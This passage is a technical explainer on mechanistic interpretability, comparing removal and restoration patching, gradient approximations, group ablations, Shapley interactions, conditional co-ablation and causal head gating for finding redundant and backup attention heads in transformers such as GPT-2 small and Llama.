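$$\text{removal} - \text{restoration} = TE - NDE - NIE = Y(x) - Y(x, Z(x')) - Y(x', Z(x)) + Y(x')$$

This is the interaction between the head and the rest of the network, the part of the total effect that appears only when both change together. All four terms come from runs the researcher has already done for the maps.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives this decomposition for transformers. For an attention head, the "rest" includes every route around it, both the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. The paper follows an epidemiological convention that can cause confusion, calling the removal score the "natural indirect effect" and the restoration score the "pure indirect effect".

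They also show what determines the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the head output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses the head. If the later computation is smooth, then

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top} \, \bar{H} \, \delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the output measure, as a function of the residual stream, over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the head doesn't change, if nothing else changes, or if the later computation is linear in that region.

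Prompts that differ only slightly should therefore produce similar maps. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all heads in GPT-2 small by each score and compared the rankings. On a task where one word changes from singular to plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the names traded places, but 0.509 when three unrelated names replaced them. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for IOI fell to 0.15. A high correlation alone doesn't justify choosing the name swap, because some heads write the same vector for both of its prompts and so cannot score.

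Testing a method only on artificial models may never expose the problem. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs.

In statistics, *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) tests whether an interaction term of this kind differs significantly from zero, and drops it from the decomposition if it does not. One can run the same test for a head by resampling the prompt pairs.

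### Reading the pair of scores

Heads A and B, which each write 1 on the behaviour prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, show how the scores relate to redundancy. For either head, the three readouts give:

| Readout | Removal | Restoration | Removal minus restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B (additive) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| min(1, A + B) (either suffices) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| max(0, A + B − 1) (both needed) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

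The earlier interactions for these readouts were 0, 1 and −1. Their signs are reversed because the earlier formula compared the joint loss with the sum of the single losses, whereas the present one compares gains from the counterfactual run.

This suggests a rule for reading a head's pair of scores:

| Removal | Restoration | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | About equally high | The head's contribution adds to that of the rest |
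| Low | High | Something else can cover for the head |
| High | Low | The head needs other parts that the counterfactual prompt also changes |
| Low | Low | The head is unused, or single tests cannot detect its part |

The IOI circuit broadly fits the rule. Vaidvanathan and colleagues find a negative interaction for name mover 9.9 and a positive one for S-inhibition head 8.6. The backup name movers have low removal scores because of a negative interaction. The duplicate token and previous token heads have restoration scores near zero because their output is useful only when other heads are also active.

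The rule can fail if the output measure is nonlinear. In the earlier example of two heads that each add 1 to the logit difference, both tests give an effect of 1 in logits. But removing one head lowers the probability by 0.15, while restoring one raises it by 0.23, so purely additive heads look partly redundant when the effect is measured in probabilities.

Low scores on both maps are the hardest result to interpret. Suppose three heads each write 1, and the behaviour needs any two of them. Removing one head doesn't affect the behaviour because the other two are enough, and restoring only one head doesn't bring it back. All three heads therefore score zero on both maps, even though together they produce the whole behaviour.

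A perfectly dormant backup head, one that writes only when the main head is missing, also scores zero both times. It writes nothing on the behaviour prompt because the main head is present, and nothing on the counterfactual prompt because the information it would need is absent. Its output is the same in both runs, so swapping the two outputs changes nothing. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are easier to detect because they already write something when the model is intact.

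### Which gates the two tests can find

According to Chen and colleagues, removal and restoration both find all inputs of ADDER gates, but only removal finds all inputs of AND gates, and only restoration finds all inputs of OR gates.

To prove this, let every input be 1 on the behaviour prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, and let the gate feed directly into the output. An AND gate is on only if all its inputs are on. In the behaviour run, switching off any one input turns the gate off, so removal detects each input. In the counterfactual run, switching on one input leaves the others off and the gate stays off, so restoration detects none. An OR gate is on if any input is on, so restoration detects each input and removal detects none. In an ADDER gate, each input changes the sum by its own amount in either run, so both methods detect it.

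The assumption that the gate feeds directly into the output matters because a later gate can hide the effect of an earlier one. In the any-two-of-three example, the readout is equivalent to three AND gates, one for each pair of heads, feeding an OR gate, so neither test finds any of the heads.

Chen and colleagues based their labels for connections in the IOI task on this result. They labelled a connection AND if only the removal search keeps it, OR if only the restoration search does, and ADDER if both do. The OR connections mostly come from components with the same function. They include connections from several induction heads to the S-inhibition heads and from several S-inhibition heads to the backup name movers. The AND connections include those from the duplicate token heads and the previous token heads to an induction head, which needs both.

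Heads with the same function need not feed an OR gate. Chen and colleagues classify the connections from the three name movers to the output as ADDER connections. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 share a layer and a function, but under this classification their contributions to the output add up.

The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the restoration search keeps many more than the removal search, weak additive connections appear only in the larger set and are labelled OR. If it keeps many fewer, they are labelled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the same number of connections in both searches, which assumes but does not guarantee that the two cut-offs match. The results also depend on the search method, since a greedy search found about equal numbers of the three types, while gradient-based ranking and learned masks found far fewer OR connections. The experiments therefore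 don't establish how common OR gates are in GPT-2 small.

Chen and colleagues found that removing one OR connection has little effect, but they measured the effect with the KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change. Two weak additive connections can therefore give a similar result, so the finding does not establish that the connections act as an OR. Measuring logit differences would distinguish the two cases better.

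They also acknowledge that the practical gain is limited. A circuit found by the combined search reproduces the behaviour about as well as one found by the removal search alone. Its advantages are that removing it from the model does more damage than removing an equally large circuit found by the ordinary search, and that the result varies less between random seeds.

### Why greedy search keeps one of two heads

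Unlike a head map, ACDC, the automated search introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, leaves out connections whose removal makes little difference while it tests the rest. It works backwards from the output, temporarily cutting each component's incoming connections one at a time and measuring how much further each cut moves the output from that of the full model. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC makes the cut permanent. Otherwise, it restores the connection.

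In the paper's toy model of an OR gate, heads 0.0 and 0.1 both write 1. ACDC normally tests higher-numbered heads first:

| Step | Heads still connected | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0 and 0.1 | 1 | |
| Cut 0.1 | 0.0 | 1 | No change, so 0.1 stays out |
| Cut 0.0 | Neither | 0 | Large change, so 0.0 goes back in |

With the opposite order, the search would keep head 0.1. The search finds one head because it tests that head after removing its substitute. A removal map tests each head with the other one present and finds neither. A greedy search in the restoration direction finds both heads of the OR gate but keeps only one input of an AND gate, and which one again depends on the order.

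The order can also matter in trained models. On an induction task in a two-layer model, the same paper reports better results from testing lower-numbered heads first. When a greedy search returns a single head from a layer, one can repeat the search with the heads in reverse order. If a different head survives, the first result depended on the search order as well as the model.

### Gradient approximations

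Running the model once per head becomes expensive in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by treating the network as linear around one run. To estimate how removing a head changes the output, one takes the gradient of the output measure with respect to the head output and multiplies it by the planned change:

$$\text{estimated change} = \nabla_{Z} Y(x) \cdot \big( Z(x') - Z(x) \big)$$

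According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), this takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of heads. Restoration uses the gradient from the counterfactual run instead.

The OR readout is flat at $A = B = 1$, so

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial A} \min(1, A + B) = 0 \quad \text{for } A + B > 1$$

and the estimated effect of removing A is $0 \times (0 - 1) = 0$. This happens to be correct, since removing A alone really has no effect. The gradient method misses the heads here for the same reason as the exact removal test.

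The approximation itself fails when a head matters on its own but the readout has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example that corresponds to the readout $1 - e^{-5A}$ with $A = 1$. Setting $A$ to 0 lowers the output by 0.993. The gradient at $A = 1$ is $5e^{-5}$, or about 0.034, so the estimate of this drop is too small by a factor of almost 30.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a worse failure in small models at the end of training, where attribution patching scores were anti-correlated with the measured effects. A researcher who used those scores to choose which heads to test exactly could leave out the most important ones.

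#### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients address levelling off by averaging the gradient over many points between the two values. For the exponential readout, the average gradient between 0 and 1 is 0.993. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describe a widely used version, EAP-IG, which moves the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other, so all heads change together.

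This changes what the score means for redundant heads. Suppose A and B rise together from 0 to 1. With the OR readout, the gradient for each head is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second, so each receives a score of ½. With the AND readout, the gradient is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, which again gives ½:

| Readout | Exact removal | Gradient in the behaviour run | Exact restoration | Gradient in the counterfactual run | Average gradient, heads moving together |
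|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, A + B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| max(0, A + B − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The joint path finds both heads of the OR gate and gives each a score of ½. But it gives the same score to each of two heads that are both necessary, and to each of two additive heads of half the strength. If only A moves and B stays at 1, the average gradient for the OR readout is 0, the same as the exact effect of removing A.

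#### AtP\* and second-order corrections

Attention weights can level off too, because softmax produces values between 0 and 1. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first has an attention score 5 higher than the second, giving it a weight of 0.993. Reversing that difference lowers the weight to 0.007, a change of −0.986, but the gradient predicts a change of only about −0.07. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) credits the paper introducing AtP\* with identifying this problem. AtP\* is a modified form of attribution patching that recomputes the attention weights exactly when a query or key changes and uses the gradient for everything after that. Recomputing the weights does not help much with a map of head outputs, because replacing a head's output bypasses that head's own softmax.

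Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from the network after the replaced component. They add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. With $g$ for the gradient, $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives and $\delta$ for the change in the head output,

$$\text{corrected estimate} = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

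If the ratio of the second term to the first is near 1 or higher in absolute value, the error may be as large as the estimate. For the exponential readout, the ratio is 2.5, so this check would flag the head. The corrected estimate is still poor, at −0.118 when the true value is −0.993, because the readout bends too sharply for a single correction.

For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the replacement into several steps and correct each one. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days of GPU time per task at that scale. But removing either of the two heads that feed the OR gate has no effect on its own, so even a perfect estimate of single removals cannot replace tests in the other direction or on several heads at once.

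### A head map of Gemma-4-26B

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example from a larger model. Gemma-4-26B, a 30-layer vision-language model, receives two sample images labelled with a nonsense word and must choose whether image A or image B should have the same label. One option repeats the samples' pattern, such as small, large, small, with new objects, while the other reuses the samples' objects but breaks the pattern. The model chooses the matching pattern in 99.7% of trials.

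For the map, the matching pattern is image A in the behaviour prompt and image B in the counterfactual prompt. In a removal test, Minegishi and colleagues replaced each head's output at the position where the model predicts its answer, and measured the change in the lead of "A" over "B". If a head supports the matching pattern, its replacement value favours B, so the lead falls. If it supports the matching objects, its replacement value favours A, because those objects are in image A in the counterfactual prompt, so the lead rises.

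Most heads had almost no effect when replaced, but two stood out. Replacing head 12 in layer 28 lowered the lead by 1.02 logits, so this head normally supports the matching pattern. Replacing head 11 in layer 12 clearly raised the lead. In five other models from three families, a few heads also accounted for most of the measured effect in favour of the pattern, and the strongest head was always in the second half of the network. The measurements on these five models used only 30 trials per model.

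The removal map from Minegishi and colleagues supports the claim that a few heads have large effects when each is removed with all the others intact. This is narrower than their conclusion that a few heads carry essentially all of the causal signal. Heads that can compensate for one another's removal would be among the many with almost no effect. A restoration map on the same prompts could reveal some of them, but the paper maps only removal.

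A follow-up experiment set heads to zero and counted how often the model still chose the matching pattern. Without head 12 in layer 28, it did so in 86.7% of 60 judgements. Without the three strongest heads, two of which are in layer 28, the figure fell to 50%, which is chance. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it reached 100% even without the three heads. The paper's evidence that these heads are necessary therefore applies only to direct answers.

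We can't tell from these figures how the two heads in layer 28 share the function. Minegishi and colleagues do not report the result of zeroing the second head alone. Accuracy can also hide additive effects, because an answer changes only when the lead crosses zero.

### Which head covers for which

Scoring every head by both removal and restoration does not fully identify which components are redundant with each other. A low removal score with a high restoration score suggests that a head has a substitute, but the substitute could be in the same layer, a later layer or an MLP. Several heads with this pattern may also form more than one group of substitutes.

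Consider four heads that each write 1 on the behaviour prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. In one network, A and B can replace each other, as can C and D. In another, the interchangeable pairs are A and C, and B and D:

| Test | min(1, A + B) + min(1, C + D) | min(1, A + C) + min(1, B + D) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove any one head | Loss of 0 | Loss of 0 |
| Restore any one head | Gain of 1 | Gain of 1 |
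| Remove A and B | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0 |
| Remove A and C | Loss of 0 | Loss of 1 |

The single-head maps of the two networks are identical, so a researcher has to remove heads in pairs to find out whether B or C substitutes for A.

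## Testing heads in groups

Removing heads in groups can show which ones substitute for one another, but the number of possible groups grows quickly:

| Groups in one layer | 12 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 12 | 32 |
| Pairs | 66 | 496 |
| Triples | 220 | 4,960 |
| All subsets | 4,096 | about 4.3 billion |

At 1,000 runs per second, testing every subset of heads in a layer takes about four seconds per prompt pair for 12 heads and about 50 days for 32 heads.

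A full test in both directions doubles these numbers. Replacing heads 9.6 and 9.9 in the behaviour run makes layer 9 write the same vectors as restoring its other ten heads in the counterfactual run. The results can still differ because the rest of the network processes a different prompt in each run.

### From the whole layer to pairs

It makes sense to start with the test that needs the least compute and continue only if the results show that more tests are needed. Let $L(M)$ be the drop in the logit difference when one replaces all heads in group $M$ together.

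1. Replace each head alone and then the whole layer, and compare the joint loss with the sum of the single losses.
2. Replace every pair, and calculate its interaction, $L(\{i,j\}) - L(\{i\}) - L(\{j\})$.
3. Add up all the single losses and pair interactions. If the total differs from the joint loss of the layer, some interactions involve three or more heads, and one has to search larger groups.

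The first step alone can be misleading. For example, four heads A, B, C and D might each write 1 on the behaviour prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, with a readout of $\min(1, A + B) + \max(0, C + D - 1)$. The first term is 1 if either A or B writes 1, and the second is 1 only if both C and D do.

| Heads replaced | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| C and D | 2 | 1 |
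| All four | 2 | 2 |

The joint loss of all four heads equals the sum of their single losses, even though neither pair is additive, because the two pairs' interactions, 1 and −1, cancel out. Only the pair tests show these interactions.

Pair tests can also fail. If any one of three heads is enough, so that the readout is $\min(1, A + B + C)$, removing one or two of them has no effect. The third step would detect this case, because the single losses and pair interactions add up to 0 while the joint loss is 1.

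### Top-k and greedy selection

When there are too many groups to test, researchers can build a group one head at a time. Vig and colleagues compared two ways to do this in their study of gender bias. Top-k selection measures each head's effect alone and takes the $k$ strongest heads. Greedy selection starts with the strongest head and repeatedly adds the head that most increases the joint effect. Choosing ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 144 tests with top-k selection and 1,395 with greedy selection.

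Vig and colleagues found that intervening on ten heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. They also found that many heads reduce the effect, so the other 134 may still play a part. For example, if four heads contribute 4, 3, 2 and −2, their joint effect is 7, which the first two reach alone because the last two cancel out.

The two methods treat heads with a shared function differently:

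| Readout | Test | Top-2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, A + B) | Restoration | Selects both | Selects one, because the other then adds nothing |
| min(1, A + B) | Removal | No head stands out | No head stands out at the first step |
| max(0, A + B − 1) | Restoration | No head stands out | No head stands out at the first step |
| max(0, A + B − 1) | Removal | Selects both | Selects one, because the other then adds nothing |

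Greedy selection gives a smaller group but leaves out duplicate heads. Top-k selection with the restoration test is better for finding every head that can perform a function.

#### Why the heads looked independent

Vig and colleagues also compared the effect of changing all heads together with the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. They found a difference of only 0.7% to 11.3% and concluded that the heads work mostly independently. In the IOI circuit, by contrast, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one separately. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

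One is the size of the effect. On the Winobias sentences, changing the pronoun changed the probability ratio in GPT-2 small by about 25% on average, or roughly 0.22 on a logarithmic scale. The logit difference in IOI averages 3.56 on the same scale. A smooth nonlinear network looks more linear when the changes are small. Halving every change inside the network roughly halves the effects of single heads, but reduces the interactions between pairs to about a quarter.

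The results also depend on which mediator is replaced. Replacing only attention weights, as Vig and colleagues did, usually changes a head's output less than replacing the output itself. This method also cannot reveal heads that share the function of passing on changed value vectors.

The direction of the test may matter most. Consider a main head with a backup in a later layer that writes only when the main head is silent:

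| Test | Main head alone | Backup alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Restoration | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the removal test the heads interact strongly, but in the restoration test their effects add up exactly. Vig and colleagues used a procedure closer to restoration. They gave heads the attention weights from a sentence with the other pronoun, where the heads also perform their function, so an inactive backup head was unlikely to become active.

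Finally, interactions of opposite sign can cancel in a comparison over all 144 heads, as they did in the four-head example. The small difference that Vig and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence about how any particular pair of heads interacts.

### Shapley values and interactions

If one has tested every subset, the results still need a summary. Let $v(S)$ be the output measure when the heads in set $S$ have their behaviour outputs and the other heads in the group have their counterfactual outputs. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the total gain among the heads. To calculate it, one adds the heads one at a time, records how much each addition raises the output, and averages over all possible orders. For two heads,

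$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain from restoring A alone, and the second is the loss from removing A alone. The pair's interaction is

$$I_{AB} = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

For heads A and B, this gives:

| Readout | Shapley value of each head | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
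| A + B | 1 | 0 |
| min(1, A + B) | ½ | −1 |
| max(0, A + B − 1) | ½ | +1 |

Each head has a Shapley value of one half in both non-additive readouts, so Shapley values can't distinguish pairs where either head suffices from pairs where both are required. The interaction is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second. Computing it from removal losses reverses these signs.

One can define an interaction for every larger group too, as the part of its joint effect that no smaller group explains. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, uses the fact that a head's Shapley value is the sum of the interactions it takes part in, each divided by the number of heads involved:

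$$\phi_h = \sum_{T \ni h} \frac{I_T}{|T|}$$

Here the interaction term for a single head is the effect of that head on its own. To reduce computation, Bouchaffra keeps only the terms for single heads and pairs. This reduces the number of subsets from 4,096 to 79 for a 12-head layer, and from 4.3 billion to 529 for a 32-head layer.

The shortcut fails when several heads can replace one another. With the readout $\min(1, A + B + C)$, each head alone has an effect of 1, each pair has an interaction of −1, and the triple has an interaction of 1. Each head's exact Shapley value is $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$. Without the triple interaction it is 0, so three heads that can each produce the behaviour seem to contribute nothing.

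Bouchaffra's own version measures which position each head attends to most and how strongly these positions depend on each other statistically. It does not measure causal effects, and heads with closely related attention patterns may still write different information. Its pair term is also never negative, so a head scores higher the more it resembles the others, whereas with causal effects, having a substitute lowers a head's score.

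### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts of the IOI circuit

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single signed score for each pair is not enough. Its example is a three-input function that equals 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. Knowing any two inputs doesn't help to predict the result, so some standard pair scores are zero for every pair, although the function depends on all three inputs. Other scores divide the three-way effect among the pairs, which makes the pairs appear to interact. Aghilar and colleagues prove this for the three-input function and do not claim that it holds for every model.

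Their alternative looks at how much a head helps in every context, which means with every subset of the other heads active. They divide its largest gain into three parts:

- The unique part is the smallest gain in any context.
- The redundant part is the gain alone minus the smallest gain.
- The synergistic part is the largest gain minus the gain alone.

For heads A and B, each readout then has a different profile:

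| Readout | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| min(1, A + B) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| max(0, A + B − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Aghilar and colleagues applied this to ten heads of the IOI circuit. They tested all 1,024 subsets with mean ablation and repeated the experiment on five samples of prompts. These are their results for seven of the heads, in units of the logit difference:

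| Head | Function | Gain alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.320 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
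| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

The synergistic part is larger than the redundant part in nine of the ten heads. This is plausible for a circuit where each step depends on earlier ones.

The exception, head 9.6, has a large redundant part, which Aghilar and colleagues link to backup behaviour. But Wang and colleagues classify 9.6 as a main name mover, and substitution by other heads could explain only a small share of the redundant part, because if they made 9.6 unnecessary, its gain would fall from 0.153 to 0 and its redundant part would be only 0.153. The rest comes from contexts in which adding 9.6 makes the answer worse, perhaps because it copies the wrong name when the S-inhibition heads are missing, so "redundant" here also includes interference.

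Aghilar and colleagues also say that activation patching would almost miss heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11, because each head alone gives a small or negative gain. This is true when the test restores one head and leaves the other nine ablated. Wang and colleagues easily found 9.9 and 10.0 by replacing them in an otherwise intact model.

For each pair of heads, Aghilar and colleagues took the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy over all contexts. The paper describes pairs of heads with the same function as mainly redundant, but their average synergy is higher than their average redundancy for both the name movers (0.272 against 0.165) and the S-inhibition heads (0.200 against 0.039). The clearest redundancy, 0.226 with no synergy, was between the duplicate token head and the induction head, which both signal the repeated name. The induction head and the previous token head had a synergy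 of 0.282 and no redundancy, as expected when one head relies on the other. Each of these two results comes from a single pair. The ten heads include none of the eight backup name movers, so the experiment could not measure how the backups replace the main name movers.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation to find backups without testing all subsets. The researcher first names a primary set $P$ of heads that are known to perform the behaviour, such as the three name movers. The method then measures how much more each other head matters once the primary set is gone:

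1. Run the intact model and record its logits, $z_\varnothing$.
2. Remove each candidate head $u$ alone and record $z_u$.
3. Remove the primary set and record $z_P$.
4. Remove the primary set together with each candidate and record $z_{P \cup u}$.
5. Calculate the growth in the candidate's effect:

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(z_P - z_{P \cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\varnothing - z_u)$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. If $v_t$ is the change for token $t$ and $p_t$ is the token's probability in the intact model, then

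$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_t p_t \, (v_t - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_t p_t v_t$$

This is the variance of the changes, with more weight on likely tokens. It ignores any change that affects all logits equally, since such a change doesn't alter the probabilities. It also doesn't require the researcher to know the right answer. However, squaring removes the direction of each change, so a head that begins to oppose the answer can score as highly as one that begins to support it.

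Suppose the primary set contains only head A. If either head is enough for the behaviour, removing B has an effect of 0 while A is intact and 1 once A is removed, so B's growth is 1. If the behaviour needs both heads, the effect falls from 1 to 0 and the growth is −1. If the heads are additive, removing A doesn't change the effect of removing B, so the growth is 0.

For the IOI task, the method takes 284 runs per prompt, two for each of the 141 candidates and two for the shared references. Gong and colleagues scored 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts in about six minutes with one GPU.

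#### Why the intact model is not enough

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Their proof constructs a model with a backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$. Both have an activation of 1, and the logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1 - q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

where $a_b$ is the backup's activation, $w$ is the change in the logits that produces the behaviour, and $q$ is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent. The irrelevant head does not appear in the formula. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does. Removing either head then has no effect, and the gradient is zero for both. Any score that uses only a head's activation, gradient and single-removal effect must therefore be the same for $b$ and $n$. Once the primary set is gone, the bracket equals $a_b$, so removing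 the backup destroys the behaviour and removing $n$ still does nothing.

The proposition covers only measurements on the intact model. If $b$ is inactive on the counterfactual prompt, a restoration test would detect it, because $q$ is 0 on that prompt and restoring $b$ produces the behaviour. Even a restoration test would not detect a backup head that writes nothing until the primary heads are missing.

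A second proposition states that the change in a candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with the primary set. With three name movers, there are seven such interactions: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. The method measures their total in a single comparison, although interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

This total leaves out interactions with heads outside the primary set. Suppose any one of heads A, B and C is enough for the behaviour. If the primary set contains only A, B scores zero because C can still perform the behaviour without them. If the primary set contains both A and B, C scores 1. The method can therefore miss backup heads when the primary set is too small.

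#### Results on the IOI circuit

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues had documented. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Method | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP\* with an added correction for self-repair | Intact | 0.665 |
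| Size of the removal effect | Primary set removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both, compared | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since a version of AtP\* that also compares them reached 0.938. Part of the advantage over methods that use only the intact model comes from the test itself, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. The change in each head's direct contribution, a measure close to their original procedure, scored even higher, at 0.971.

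The top of the list can still contain mistakes when ROC-AUC is high, because only eight of the 141 candidates are backups. Average precision, which penalises mistakes near the top, was 0.557 out of 1, compared with 0.098 for AtP\*.

Gong and colleagues also checked whether removing any three heads would reveal the same backups. They drew 5,000 random sets of three and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the output. With these as primary sets, the ROC-AUC averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

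The highest-ranked heads also accounted for much of the compensation. After the name movers were removed, holding the top eight heads at the outputs they had in the intact model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Holding the eight documented backups lowered it by 0.57, and holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation. The method may therefore find useful heads that are missing from the documented list.

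Gong and colleagues also tested whether a circuit responds to the loss of the name movers as the full model does. They call the difference between the two responses incompleteness. It was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and fell to 0.24 after they added the top eight heads. Choosing heads only by the size of their effect after the removal lowered it further, to 0.18, although this method was worse at identifying the backups. Adding any head that matters in the damaged model lowers incompleteness, whether or not that head is a backup.

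The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across 12 tests on four kinds of head, the growth score correlated positively with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In the eight models outside the GPT-2 family, the chosen heads beat random heads in all eight but beat the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

The main practical limit is that the researcher has to supply the primary set. Within one layer, the researcher can use each head as the primary set in turn, which amounts to testing all pairs. This does not identify the main head, because the interaction between two heads is the same whichever the researcher removes first.

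### Causal head gating

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, do not need a primary set or matched prompts. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and adjust all the gates together by gradient descent, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The gates should make the correct text as likely as possible. For a dataset of prompts $x$ and target texts $y$, they minimise

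$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \; - \; \lambda \sum_h \log \frac{G_h}{1 - G_h}$$

where $G_h$ is the gate of head $h$. Nam and colleagues limit the size of the second term, so that it mainly moves gates that make little difference to the predictions. They fit the gates three times:

1. With $\lambda = 0$, to get a common starting point.
2. From there with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes gates towards 1. The result is $G^+$.
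3. From the same starting point with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes gates towards 0. The result is $G^-$.

Comparing the last two fits gives each head a label:

| Label | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ |

To check the labels, Nam and colleagues started from $G^+$ and switched heads on and off in order of their scores. The correct text became less likely without the facilitating heads and more likely without the interfering ones. The irrelevant heads made almost no difference. A closed gate sets a head's output to zero, so the method has the same weaknesses as zero ablation.

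A head may also be labelled irrelevant because another head can substitute for it. With the readout $\min(1, A + B)$, a negative $\lambda$ lowers the two gates until they add up to 1. The penalty doesn't determine how they divide this total, because it adds the gates' log-odds, which cancel for any pair that adds up to 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.5 and 0.5. The starting point then determines which head keeps its gate open, so one fit may label A facilitating and B irrelevant, while another may do the reverse.

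#### What repeated fits show

Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds on several Llama 3 models. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the share of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5 was:

| Task | In all ten fits | In at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Across all tasks and models, 84% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one fit. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that overlap little and are each sufficient for a task. Mathematics relies on a more stable set, perhaps because it needs more heads at once.

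Some of this variation may come from the fitting procedure. On syntax, about a quarter of heads were facilitating in a typical fit. If each fit chose a quarter of the heads at random, about 95% would appear at least once in ten fits and almost none would appear every time. The observed figures were 68.5% and 1.4%, so the choice is not purely random, but it remains unclear how much of the variation is due to real alternatives.

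One could test this by comparing which heads are facilitating in each fit. Two heads that replace each other should seldom both be facilitating in the same fit, and removing both should do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Ten fits are too few to establish this for most pairs, but they could help identify which pairs to remove together.

#### Agreement with mediation analysis

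Nam and colleagues compared their facilitation scores with restoration tests, a form of mediation analysis, in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In six tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, the model saw ten worked examples. The counterfactual prompts shuffled the answers, and the researchers restored one head at a time. They made the same kind of comparison for heads that follow abstract patterns, such as repeating the first of two words. In both cases, the heads identified by mediation analysis had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest.

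This comparison used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, because a head with a substitute may be facilitating in only some of them. This is a reasonable way to look for heads that belong to at least one sufficient set, but it is lenient, because many heads reach a high score at least once. The agreement supports using the highest score over many fits, but a single fit could still miss a head that mediation analysis finds.

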